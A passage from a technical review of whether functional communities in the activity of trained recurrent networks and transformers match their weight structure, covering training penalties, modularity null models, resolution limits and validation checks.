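After training, Liu and colleagues grouped the units by task variance, the measure that Yang and colleagues had used. Only about 100 of the 400 units were active enough to matter, and the groups formed visible patches on the grid. Liu and colleagues measured the patches by the fraction of isolated units, which have no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, and by the average size of the groups on the grid. In the network trained with the distance penalty, both values were significantly lower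 than in 10,000 random rearrangements of the active units. Networks trained with L1 regularisation alone, or with no regularisation, did not differ from the rearrangements.

The comparison with L1 is less informative than it looks, because nothing in L1 training depends on a unit's position. Its functional groups should therefore be scattered at random even if its weights match them perfectly. It would be fairer to swap the positions of units in the trained L1 network to shorten the wiring, and then measure the patches. If patches appeared, the weights must have matched the functional groups before the swap.

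The recurrent weights in Liu and colleagues' network fall off quickly with distance, which is better evidence for a match. Units with similar functions are close together, so they should also have stronger connections. The weights have a second, smaller peak at a distance of about 0.6, which Liu and colleagues attribute to connections between modules. However, a network can solve these 20 tasks with no recurrent connections except from each unit to itself. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 84 harder tasks that require units to work together, with the units arranged in a line, and again found that units in the same group were close together.

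Also in 2023, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues introduced spatially embedded recurrent networks, which combine distance with a measure of communication. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, trained large numbers of these networks, each with 100 units in a 5-by-5-by-4 box. The penalty is

Σ_ij |W_ij| D_ij C_ij

where C_ij is the communicability of units i and j, which takes into account every route between them, direct and indirect. The task was to remember a goal's location on a grid and, after a delay, choose whichever of two options was closer to it. The recurrent weights became more modular during training than those of L1 networks. The same happened in networks of spiking units that classified spoken digits. L1 networks also became more modular as they trained, which fits the four-unit example above.

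Sheeran and colleagues also found that the weight in the spatial networks was concentrated in relatively few connections. Longer connections tended to have a smaller share of it (r = −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end). *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) describes networks that learn both their weights and the positions of their units. With a distance penalty, these networks' weights were even more concentrated than those of the comparison networks.

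However, a distance penalty can raise modularity without creating any groups. In a ring of 100 units where each connects only to its two neighbours, no unit belongs with one neighbour more than the other. Yet cutting the ring into ten segments of ten leaves 90% of the connections inside segments and gives a modularity of 0.8. High modularity in the weights therefore doesn't show that they match the functional communities. Testing for a match requires scoring the same partition on both the correlations and the weights.

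### Penalising shared information

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, scored the same partition on both the functional connectivity matrix and the weight matrix. They divided the recurrent units into two equal groups before training, then penalised mutual information between the groups during training. Mutual information measures how much knowing one group's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's, and it is zero if the two are statistically independent.

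Mutual information is hard to calculate for many units at once, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate it. This estimator receives the activity of both groups and learns to tell genuine pairs of states from pairs shuffled across time and trials. It gets 20 training steps for every step of the main network, whose loss is

loss = task error + λ_reg × (half the sum of squared weights) + λ_I × (estimated mutual information)

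The penalty doesn't specify what either group should do. In one task, the network must store two independent binary values, each of which changes when a pulse arrives on one of its own input channels. In the other, it must separate a Lorenz signal and a Rössler signal from their sum. For the second task, Tomoda and colleagues used a gated network, whose units learn when to keep or replace their state.

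They calculated modularity for the two chosen groups rather than searching for the best partition. They used absolute correlations for functional modularity and absolute recurrent weights, summed over both directions, for structural modularity. The table gives averages and standard deviations, which are taken over 20 runs in the first two columns.

| | Remembering two values | Separating two signals | Separating two signals, without L2 |
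|---|---|---|---|
| Functional modularity | 0.299 ± 0.153 | 0.375 ± 0.090 | 0.380 ± 0.075 |
| Structural modularity | 0.114 ± 0.049 | 0.088 ± 0.035 | 0.013 ± 0.006 |

Structural modularity for two equal groups is at most 0.5. If the groups also have equal total weight, a modularity of 0.114 means that about 61% of the weight lies within groups, compared with about 50% by chance. The recurrent weights therefore match the functional groups more closely than chance would predict, but still loosely. In the memory task, the input and read-out weights also specialised, with each group mainly receiving the pulses for one value and mainly contributing to the corresponding output.

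Only about half of the memory runs produced clearly modular weights. In the other ten, structural modularity stayed below 0.1. Tomoda and colleagues describe these as runs in which functions separated but the weights did not reorganise. In the example they show, however, one group handled both values, while the other, group 1, lost most of its connections and produced mostly noise. Noise shares no information with the other group's activity, so this outcome satisfies the penalty without dividing the work. Group 1 was not a functional community either, because its units hardly correlated with one another.

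In the ten successful runs, functional modularity rose rapidly within the first 300 training steps, while structural modularity rose more gradually. The order was the same in the separation task. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialisation comes first and probably drives the change in the weights. But training changes activity only by changing weights, so some weights must have changed before the functions could separate.

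A more likely explanation is that small, coordinated changes in the weights can reorganise activity without much effect on structural modularity. Suppose a network has 100 units in two groups of 50, and random recurrent weights with a typical size of 0.1. Raising every weight within each group by 0.01 adds half of the group's average activity to each unit's input, which could easily make activity within the group rise and fall together. But the random weights are typically ten times larger than this change, so the average absolute weight within groups rises by only about half a percent, and structural modularity by about 0.001.

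This would also explain the effect of L2 regularisation in the table. Without L2, functional modularity is just as high, but structural modularity almost disappears. L2 gradually shrinks random weights that the task doesn't need, which makes the coordinated weights stand out. On this account, the functional organisation was in the weights from the start, but structural modularity was a poor way to detect it.

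The order also depends on where the pressure acts. Tomoda and colleagues' main penalty acts on activity. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports the reverse order in spatially embedded networks that model the brain. Geometry shaped these networks first, and they then lost part of the resulting structure as they learned the task.

The separation task uses the same two chaotic systems as Lu and Bassett's reservoir, but it gives the network both signals at once, so each of the two groups can handle one system. This often happened, but in some runs the groups did not divide neatly by system. Tomoda and colleagues also ran a standard community-detection algorithm on the correlations, without giving it the group assignments. The communities it found matched the groups almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.93 on a scale where 1 means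 identical partitions. For networks trained without the information penalty, the similarity was 0.02.

### Building modules into the wiring

If weights and functions tended to match by themselves, a network with modular wiring should develop modular functions. Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using two modules of 25 units each. The units within a module all connect to each other, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules exist. Each module sees its own image of a handwritten digit. The network must pick one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

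For this wiring, the modularity of the connections is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which runs from 0 when all connections between modules exist to 0.5 when none do. Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation in three ways:

- Probing: they trained a separate classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity. A specialised module reveals its own digit but not the other.
- Ablation: they trained a classifier on both modules, then blanked out one module and measured how much worse the classifier became at each digit.
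- Correlation: they compared a module's states across pairs of trials that shared one digit. In a specialised module, sharing its own digit makes the states much more similar, while sharing the other digit makes little difference.

Each module's score difference is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The network's specialisation is half the gap between the two modules' differences. For example, if module 1 scores 0.9 for the first digit and 0.2 for the second, its difference is 0.7. If module 2 has the opposite scores, its difference is −0.7, and the network's specialisation is 0.7. Specialisation would be 0 if both modules carried equal information about both digits.

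All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.11, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Cutting these to a single connection each way raises Q only to 0.498. So almost all of the change in function happens within the top fifth of the scale, where Q is nearly the same for a network with ten connections each way (0.484) as for one with a single connection.

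Béna and Goodman's measures show what information each module carries, but not whether the network uses it. Tanner and colleagues tested for use by lesioning the communities they found after ordinary training.

Specialisation depends on more than the number of links. When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialise, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. They specialised more when each received letters from a different set than when both received digits from the same set. When both modules received both images, specialisation was lower overall and depended mainly on module size. The modules split the digits between them only when they were too small for one module to recognise both. Forcing each module's output through a layer of five units also increased specialisation.

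The read-out mattered too. When each module had its own read-out and the more confident one determined the answer, one module often determined every answer and needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a form of specialisation, in which one module produces the answer and the other supplies context, but their measures don't detect it.

Specialisation also changed from step to step while the weights stayed fixed. With many links, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling as they exchanged more information. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules at first specialised in the digit that was present. So even when the wiring imposes two modules, their functions depend on the input and the time window, much as functional communities do.

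Together with Tomoda and colleagues' results, this suggests that modular weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for separate functions. Functions separated in Tomoda and colleagues' networks at an average structural modularity of only about 0.1, but barely separated in Béna and Goodman's at 0.4. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because one uses the size of the weights and the other only counts connections. But the difference in training is probably more important. Tomoda and colleagues penalised shared information directly, while Béna and Goodman limited the channels that could carry it, and even a few channels can carry a single bit.

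### What a match costs and what it explains

The drop in performance is often small, but it depends on the task. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compared feed-forward networks and a small transformer trained with and without their method.

| Task | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Three classification tasks (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Three mathematical formulas (error) | 0.0058, 0.000011, 0.00012 | 0.0074, 0.000085, 0.0013 |
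| Learning a line from an example (error) | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |

The errors on formulas remained small but grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11. A classifier can still rank the right answer first when its outputs become less exact, so a similar loss of precision may not show up in its accuracy.

Liu and colleagues found that the distance penalty gave a better trade-off than L1 between accuracy and the number of active units in recurrent networks whose units formed a grid. When the units formed a line, the two penalties gave about the same trade-off, including on the 84 harder tasks. The information penalty did not significantly change how accurately Tomoda and colleagues' networks remembered the two values (the mean squared error was 0.146 with the penalty and 0.166 without it). Accuracy did rise with the number of links between modules in Béna and Goodman's experiment, which is unsurprising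 because extra links also give the network more weights to train.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, built a recurrent network by adding modules as a memory task became harder. The network trained faster and generalised better than an equivalent non-modular one. It also performed well when they fixed the weights inside the modules and trained only the connections between them.

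It is less clear that the modularity itself causes such gains. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of recurrent network on three decision tasks. Some used the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and some took their starting weights from correlations between those neurons' activity. One kind used both, together with a communicability penalty, and reached a modularity of 0.4 to 0.5 and accuracies of 92%, 87% and 95%. A version with a different communicability penalty was much less modular but slightly more accurate, at 99%, 88% and 95%. A third kind, with ordinary starting weights, became as modular as the first but performed poorly on two of the tasks.

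The functional starting weights helped the most, but performance was about as good when Shakiba and colleagues shuffled which neuron received which weights. Functional connectivity can therefore be a useful source of weights even when the network does not preserve the match between a neuron's function and its position.

The case that training can make networks easier to explain is strongest when the task itself has independent parts. Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a network to calculate two formulas, one using only inputs 1 and 3 and the other only inputs 2 and 4. The network split into two separate parts, so a diagram of the weights shows which inputs affect which output. The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* reports that the method gave the highest modularity on every problem tested.

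The weights can reveal a network's modules without revealing how they work together. Another of Liu, Gan and Tegmark's networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Its weights formed three parallel modules, which the researchers then removed one at a time. Removing any one of them cut the accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, which showed that the modules depended on each other. The researchers concluded that the modules combine their results in something like a vote.

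A matched network also differs from the one that ordinary training would have produced. The added penalty may favour another solution to the same task, just as Qian and Pehlevan's penalty led a network to use oscillations instead of fixed points. This doesn't matter to someone who can choose how to train a network and wants one that is easy to inspect. Someone who has to explain an existing network can use a modular substitute to form hypotheses, but still has to test them on the original.

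## How much do the communities depend on the analyst's choices?

To find communities in a network's activity, an analyst has to make several choices, such as which input to use and how to start the search algorithm. Some choices only affect how much the result depends on chance, which a longer recording or more runs of the algorithm will reduce. Others change what question the analysis answers, so two careful analysts can find different communities in the same network without either making a mistake.

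### What goes into the correlation matrix

The analyst first chooses which input to give the network and how long to record it. In a short recording, even unrelated units will correlate by chance. The correlation between two independent signals sampled at T independent moments is typically about 1/√T in size, or 0.1 for 100 samples and 0.01 for 10,000. But activity in a recurrent network often changes gradually, so each sample nearly repeats the one before, and 10,000 steps may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent samples.

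*Community detection for correlation matrices* (MacMahon and Garlaschelli, 2013) separates structure from noise with a method that needs more time points than units. Wang and Wang used a window of 150 steps for 2,000 units on the Lorenz attractor, which is far too few for this method. But a longer window is not always better, because it may combine periods in which the network is doing different things.

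The analyst must also decide whether to subtract the average response to each type of trial before computing correlations. *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas* describes this as standard procedure in research on correlated spike counts, which aims to study interactions between neurons rather than their shared responses to a task. Suppose s is 1 on trials where signal 1 is larger and −1 on the others, and e is a fluctuation within trials with mean 0 and variance 0.25. If one unit's activity is s + e and another's is s − e, their correlation is 0.6. Subtracting the average for each type of trial leaves e and −e, which have a correlation of −1, so two units that would probably have shared a community now belong in different ones.

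*A cortical hierarchy of localized and distributed processes* calls subtracting the average response critical for avoiding false positives, but it also describes an alternative, which is to take each brain region's peak activity in each block of a task and correlate the peaks across blocks. In a trained network, the average response may be what the analyst wants to explain. In Tanner and colleagues' judgement network, for example, subtracting it would probably remove much of the shared activity in the two communities that respond to the start and end of the waiting period. If a network has no noise and every trial starts in the same state with the same input, the subtraction would leave nothing to correlate.

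The choice of similarity measure also matters. Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, applied 239 measures to the same brain recordings from 326 adults. Depending on the measure, structural connectivity explained between 0 and 25% of the variation in functional connectivity. Measures related to partial correlation were among the best at matching structural connectivity.

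A partial correlation is the correlation between two units after accounting for their linear relationships with all the others. When unit 3 drives units 1 and 2, as in an earlier example, their correlation is 0.5 but their partial correlation is 0. Partial correlation can also create links. If units 1 and 2 are independent, and unit 3 adds up their activity and its own noise, each with variance 1, the correlation between units 1 and 2 is 0 but their partial correlation is −0.5. The measure is also poorly suited to a reservoir in which 2,000 units follow three signals, because the other units predict each unit almost perfectly and the partial correlations depend on the tiny part they don't predict.

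Correlating each unit's activity with the others' earlier activity can reveal a direction of influence that ordinary correlations miss. The resulting matrix may not be symmetric, so it requires a directed version of modularity. When a trained network's weights are available, they already show the wiring, so there is no reason to prefer a measure because it closely matches the wiring. Pearson correlation is a sensible choice for summarising which units rise and fall together.

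### Negative correlations

*Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to handle negative correlations: taking their absolute values or ignoring them. Suppose units a and b have a correlation of 0.5, as do c and d, and every other pair has a correlation of −0.5. If we ignore the negative values, the communities are {a, b} and {c, d}. If we take absolute values, all links have the same weight and the best partition puts all four units together.

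Absolute values make sense when a community should contain all the units that carry a signal, whichever way they respond to it. Tomoda and colleagues used them this way. In Tanner and colleagues' judgement network, however, absolute values would tend to merge the two communities that follow opposite evidence, so researchers could no longer use lesions to distinguish their roles.

Tanner and colleagues kept the signs by scoring positive and negative links separately. Masuda and colleagues object that this method assumes the links can vary independently, which correlations cannot do. For example, if two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. The same objection applies to the standard null model.

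### Why the standard null model does not suit correlations

Modularity compares each link with the weight expected under a null model, k_i k_j / 2m, where k_i is the total link weight at unit i and 2m is the sum of these totals. MacMahon and Garlaschelli worked out what this expression means for a correlation matrix. If the diagonal is included, k_i is the covariance between unit i and the summed activity of all units, after rescaling each unit to a variance of 1. It follows that

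k_i k_j / 2m = corr(x_i, x_total) × corr(x_j, x_total)

The standard null model sets the expected correlation between two units to the product of their correlations with the total, whereas independent units would have an expected correlation of 0. A pair counts as strongly linked only if its correlation exceeds this product. Units in a large community contribute much of the total, so they correlate strongly with it and the expected correlation between them is high.

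In an example with ten units, eight form one group and two form another. The correlation between units is 0.5 within a group and 0 across groups. Including the diagonal, each unit's correlations sum to 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 in the large group and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in the small group, so 2m = 8 × 4.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 39.

| Pair of units | Correlation | Expected under the standard null model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
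| Both in the group of eight | 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| Both in the group of two | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| One in each group | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

Every pair of units in the large group has a correlation slightly below its expected value, so the partition with the highest modularity keeps the small group together and splits the large one into eight single units. Its modularity is 0.170, compared with 0.142 for the true groups. If the expected correlation between different units were set to 0, the true groups would have the highest modularity.

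Setting the diagonal to zero, as in the first section's example, also gives the correct partition here. The expected correlations become 0.42 in the large group and 0.01 in the small one, so the bias remains but is too weak to change the partition. Papers may not mention how they set the diagonal, but this choice can determine whether the analysis finds the largest community.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli propose null models that suit correlations better. One uses random matrix theory to estimate which patterns in the correlation matrix could be noise. For N independent signals at T independent time points, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix should stay below about (1 + √(N/T))², so the null model includes every pattern whose eigenvalue is below that limit. Another version also includes the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, which is assumed to affect every unit. In simulations with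 1,000 signals in eight known groups, this version recovered the groups perfectly or almost perfectly, even with strong noise.

They also applied it to the daily returns of 445 American stocks over ten years. The standard null model and one with an expected correlation of 0 both put all the stocks in one community, because the whole market tends to rise and fall together. When they treated this shared movement as background, they found five communities.

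The same approach could be a mistake for a trained network, because in the judgement task the largest pattern might be the evidence, which the network has to compute. Masuda and colleagues note that treating the largest pattern as a common trend makes sense only if all its entries have the same sign. That condition is easy to check, and it would fail if some units rise with the evidence while others fall.

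Whether communities are statistically significant also depends on the null model. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) compares several null models on five data sets. None of the data sets had significant communities under the null model that includes both noise and the largest pattern. Under another null model, even matrices that preserved only each variable's variance and total correlation with the others had significant communities. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026) points out that a null model designed for correlations may not suit other similarity measures. Tanner and colleagues used cosine similarities to partition input weights and Jacobian rows, and these similarities may need their own null model.

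### The resolution limit

Maximizing modularity can also merge groups that are obviously separate. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Every node links to the other four in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Keeping the groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging them in neighbouring pairs gives 0.888.

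Whether modularity treats two groups as one depends on the size of the rest of the network, because the expected number of links between them shrinks as the network grows. Each group has 10 internal links and 2 external ones, so it has 22 of the 660 link ends in the 30-group network. The expected number of links between two groups is 22 × 22 / 660, or 0.73, so merging two groups joined by a single link raises modularity. With only 20 groups, the expected number would be 1.1 and the groups would stay separate.

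This problem does not affect every weighted network. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that it disappears if the same external weight is spread evenly over links to all the other groups. Correlation matrices are also dense, so they may escape it, but only if the correlations between groups stay close to their expected values.

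Analysts can adjust the size of the communities by multiplying the expected weight by a resolution parameter, γ. In the first section's example of four units, the strong links were 0.8, the weak ones 0.1 and the expected weight 0.25. If γ is below 0.4, even the weak links exceed γ × 0.25 and all four units form one community. If γ is above 3.2, even the strong links are below γ × 0.25 and every unit is alone. Between these values, the communities are {a, b} and {c, d}. A partition that stays the same over a wide range of γ is more convincing than one that appears at a single setting. A difference such as three communities in one task and two in another could also depend on γ.

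There may be no single value of γ that is right for the whole network. *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (Xiang and Hu, 2011) shows that raising γ can split large communities before small ones can be detected. Changing γ also cannot correct the bias in the standard null model, because it multiplies all the expected correlations by the same factor.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

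The order in which the Louvain algorithm visits the units can change the result, and analysts usually randomise it. This matters because, as Good and colleagues show, the best partition often scores only slightly higher than others. In a network of k similar groups with few links between them, merging two groups lowers modularity by at most 2/k². With 20 groups, that loss is at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to combine the 20 groups, and many of them score close to the maximum.

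These partitions can differ even in their largest groups. In a 482-node network of a bacterium's metabolism, the two largest groups accounted for almost half of the disagreement between high-scoring partitions. Good and colleagues also found that the maximum modularity tends to rise with the size of the network and the number of groups, so a higher score does not show that one network is more modular than another of a different size.

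There are far fewer alternatives when there are only a few groups. With four groups, as in Tanner and colleagues' judgement network, merging two can lower modularity by as much as 0.125. But a network with few communities can still have many equally good partitions if its units vary continuously.

Suppose 99 units each mix two independent signals of equal variance, p and q. Each unit weights p by cos θ and q by sin θ, and the units' angles θ are evenly spaced around a circle. The correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between them. There is no boundary between groups of units, since every unit has a correlation of 0.998 with each of its neighbours.

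If we take 0 as the expected correlation between different units, the best partition still divides the circle into three arcs of 33 units. The average correlation is 0.67 within these communities and −0.34 between them. Moving all three boundaries by one unit gives another partition with the same score, and there are 33 such partitions in total, so different runs of the algorithm could return different ones.

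Tanner and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm, and Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues recommend combining the results of many runs into consensus communities. One way is to record how often each pair of units shares a community, then partition the resulting matrix. The matrix is worth examining first, because if a network has distinct groups, most pairs should be together in nearly all runs or nearly none. On the circle, if all 33 partitions are equally likely, the share of runs in which two units are together falls steadily with the distance between them, and is two-thirds for units 11 places apart. A second round of modularity maximisation would hide this gradual decline by drawing boundaries again.

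### Why shuffling the labels is an easy test

Researchers often test whether a partition fits a correlation matrix by shuffling the community labels among the units and recalculating the modularity. Tanner and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each of two partitions, one based on Jacobian rows and the other on input weights, and both passed easily.

Shuffling keeps the sizes of the communities but removes any relationship between the labels and the activity. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the partition is related to the correlations, but not that the network has sharp boundaries. The circle of units passes easily, because shuffling its labels brings the average correlation to about zero both within and between communities. Any partition that groups similar units will probably pass, wherever its boundaries are.

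A harder test would keep similar units together and move only the boundaries. On the circle, this means rotating the three arcs. The original partition would score no better than the rotated ones, which correctly shows that its boundaries are arbitrary. Tanner and colleagues used a test of this kind for their brain data. Nearby regions tend to have similar activity, so even an arbitrary division into compact patches would beat shuffled labels. They therefore compared their partitions with 100 random ones that roughly preserved this spatial pattern. For a trained network, similarity of input weights could replace physical distance.

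### Communities and principal components

Principal component analysis summarises activity without dividing the units into communities. It first finds the pattern across units that accounts for the most variance. Each later pattern accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. For a given number of dimensions, no other linear summary reconstructs the activity with a smaller squared error.

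Tanner and colleagues reconstructed activity from community averages, and the reconstructions correlated with the original activity at 0.71 and 0.69. This shows that the averages are a useful summary, but not that the units form distinct groups. On the circle, which has no boundaries, units still correlate with their community's average at a mean of 0.83. Two principal components would reconstruct the circle's activity perfectly, because every unit is a mixture of two signals. The circle has no noise and only two dimensions, so it should not be used as a benchmark for a real network, but it shows that a continuous arrangement can produce correlations at least as high as those Tanner and colleagues found.

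The average activity of the communities also correlated strongly with the first principal components (0.89 on average in the judgement task and 0.95 in the cue task), so the two methods captured much the same activity in these networks. Communities add a list of units to examine or lesion together, but its value depends on whether the boundaries between communities are meaningful.

### Grouping units by what they do to the output

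Analysts can group units by their effects as well as by how their responses correlate. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two approaches in feed-forward networks that recognise handwritten digits. They analysed 249 trained and 500 untrained networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units.

They used four basic measures of similarity, each with and without normalisation:

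- whether two units' activity varies together across images, ignoring the sign
- whether two units are sensitive to the same changes in the image
- whether changes in two units' activity affect the same outputs
- whether the effect of one unit's activity on the error depends on the other's activity

The first two measures concern influences on the units, which Lange and colleagues call upstream, and the other two concern the units' effects, which they call downstream. They grouped the units by maximising modularity for each measure, then compared the groups within the same layer of the same network. The two upstream measures usually agreed well with each other, as did the two downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. Training reduced this difference only slightly.

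Units in a community found from correlations may not play the same role in producing the output, because functional connectivity measures how similar their activity is, not their effects. For example, two units may respond to the same curved stroke, but one may support the answer "3" and the other "8".

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, greatly increased modularity. They concluded that dropout made units near-copies of each other, which is different from dividing the work among specialised groups. They question whether the standard null model suits functional similarity.

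These results come from feed-forward networks that perform one simple task. In a recurrent network, a unit's activity affects other units and can later feed back to it, so upstream and downstream similarity might agree more closely. In the nearest equivalent test, by Tanner and colleagues, correlations in activity only partly predicted which units had similar effects when lesioned.

### What a careful study would report

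A study that uses communities to explain a trained network should report its settings, including the input, the time window, and how it handled trial averages, negative correlations and the diagonal. These checks would address most of the problems above:

- Find the communities in one half of the recording and score them on the other half. A poor fit would suggest that they reflect chance or a temporary state.
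- Run the algorithm many times, over a range of values of γ, and report how often each pair of units shares a community.
- Repeat the analysis with a null model designed for correlations.
- Compare each unit's average correlation with its own community and with the next-closest one. If many units fit both about equally well, the boundaries are probably arbitrary.
- Compare the partition with others that also group similar units but have different boundaries, as well as with shuffled labels.
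- Reconstruct the activity from the same number of principal components, to see how much the boundaries cost.
- Give an untrained network the same input, because learning cannot explain communities that were already there.
- Train several networks from different starting weights, including different input weights, and look for communities with the same role in each.
- Lesion each community and compare the effect with lesions of many random groups. The random groups should have the same number of units and similar average activity and total read-out weight, because these can determine how much damage a lesion does.

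## Does the method carry over to language models?

Researchers can compute functional connectivity in a language model much as they do in a recurrent network. Analyzing the structural weights is harder, because most language models are transformers, which have no recurrent weight matrix. Several studies have found groups of units with related activity in transformers, and some show that deleting a few dozen units can severely damage the model. Few compare the groups with the weights.

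### Structural connectivity without a recurrent matrix

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Activity never returns to an earlier layer, except that each token the model generates becomes part of its next input.

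Each unit still has a time series, with tokens as the time steps. In a text of 1,000 tokens, every unit takes 1,000 values, so the usual formula gives the correlation between any two units. In most of these studies, a unit is one number in the residual stream or in an MLP's output.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, treat whole attention heads as the units and define structural connectivity between them. A head uses "queries" and "keys" to decide which tokens to attend to, and "values" to decide what to take from them. An earlier head can influence a later one by changing any of the three. For queries, the strength of the connection from head A to head B is

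SC_Q(A → B) = ‖W_OV^A W_QK^B‖

The first matrix describes what head A adds to the residual stream, and the second describes how head B compares tokens. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If head A adds only to the first number in the residual stream and head B's queries depend only on the second number, the strength is zero. Li and colleagues calculate similar strengths for keys and values and add the three together. The total depends on the size of the weights as well as on whether the heads use the same directions, since doubling W_OV^A doubles the total.

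For functional connectivity, they measure how much each head adds to the residual stream at each token. They then correlate these amounts between heads, after removing the part predictable from the overall size of the residual stream, which all the heads share.

Structural and functional connectivity were almost uncorrelated across all pairs of heads in different layers, with correlations of −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was higher in some parts of the networks, reaching 0.40 in the first third of Pythia's layers, but even there structural connectivity accounted for only 16% of the variation in functional connectivity. A weak match is unsurprising, because this definition of structural connectivity covers only direct connections between heads and leaves out indirect routes, the MLPs and shared input.

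Heads that share weights did behave more alike than heads that don't. Llama-3.1-8B divides the heads in each layer into groups of four that share key and value weights. The average strength of correlation was 0.36 within these groups and 0.18 between heads in different groups of the same layer. This resembles the finding in recurrent networks that units with similar input weights tend to correlate.

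Li and colleagues looked for communities only in the functional matrix. In GPT-2 Small, they compared the communities with 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence. These heads have seven roles. Depending on how the team measured correlation, 21 or 22 of the 26 fell in the main community for their role. Shuffling the roles gave about 17, and a GPT-2 with random weights gave about 18. A harder test would be to compare the communities with a simple grouping of heads by layer. Heads with the same role mostly lie in nearby layers, and heads in the same layer correlate strongly, so grouping by layer might match the roles nearly as well. The team did not remove any heads to test whether the communities matter.

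*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a different way to group GPT-2's heads, by the channels through which they communicate. The Louvain algorithm divided 133 of the 144 heads into five communities, with a modularity of 0.283. The model's five induction heads, which help it continue repeated sequences, were in the same community in all ten runs. Comparing this partition with a functional one would be a simple next step.

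No published study appears to cluster both the weights and the activity of one language model, or to look for functional communities in a modern recurrent language model such as a state-space model. The nearest work on a state-space model is *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), which groups Mamba's parameters by their estimated effects rather than by correlated activity. There would be little to cluster in Mamba's recurrent weights anyway, because each number in a layer's state feeds directly only into its own next value.

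### Communities in an untrained model

Another substitute for the weight matrix is the Jacobian from a layer's input to its output. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated it for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They also grouped the units of the residual stream by correlated activity, using the last token of each of 1,000 texts, so their correlations describe differences between texts, not changes from one token to the next.

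The communities accounted for more of the Jacobian's variation than random groups of the same sizes did. But this was also true in all 32 layers of OLMo before training, when its weights were random, and the effect there was the largest in the study. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the match between the communities and the Jacobian comes partly from the architecture, and they recommend that studies of this kind include an untrained model.

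One relationship appeared only with training. Some units have strong links to several communities, and in the trained OLMo, changes to these units tended to have larger effects on the layer's output. The relationship was significant in none of the 32 layers before training, in 14 a third of the way through, and in 24 at the end. In Gemma, however, it was significant in only 4 of 42 layers, and in 13 others such units had smaller effects than average.

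Fernando and Guitchounts calculated each Jacobian for a token on its own, so it leaves out the influence of earlier tokens, which attention is mainly there to provide. They also did not delete units to see how the model's predictions would change.

### Do the groups follow the meaning of the text?

Tanner and colleagues ran a small test on GPT-2 as a supplement to their work on recurrent networks. They gave it nine sentences, combining three topics (cars, houses and cats) with three forms ("What is a …?", "Where is the …?" and "This is a …"). They found the communities for each sentence in each of the first three layers and measured how similar the partitions were.

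In the first layer, partitions were more similar when two sentences shared a topic or a form. In the next two layers, the effect of topic remained strong but the effect of form was weaker. Tanner and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the communities carry information about content. They had also found, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, that partitions were more similar for two sets of images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

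The GPT-2 result may reflect shared words more than shared meaning. All the sentences about cars contain a word for cars, and a transformer's first layers largely reflect the words themselves. Sentences that use synonyms, such as "car" and "automobile", would help separate the two explanations. The test also has only nine pairs of sentences with the same topic, and each sentence is about five tokens long. If the correlations were computed from the tokens of a single sentence, even unrelated units would often correlate strongly by chance. Tanner and colleagues did not compare these communities with GPT-2's weights, lesion them or repeat the test in an untrained model.

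### Predicting performance from correlations

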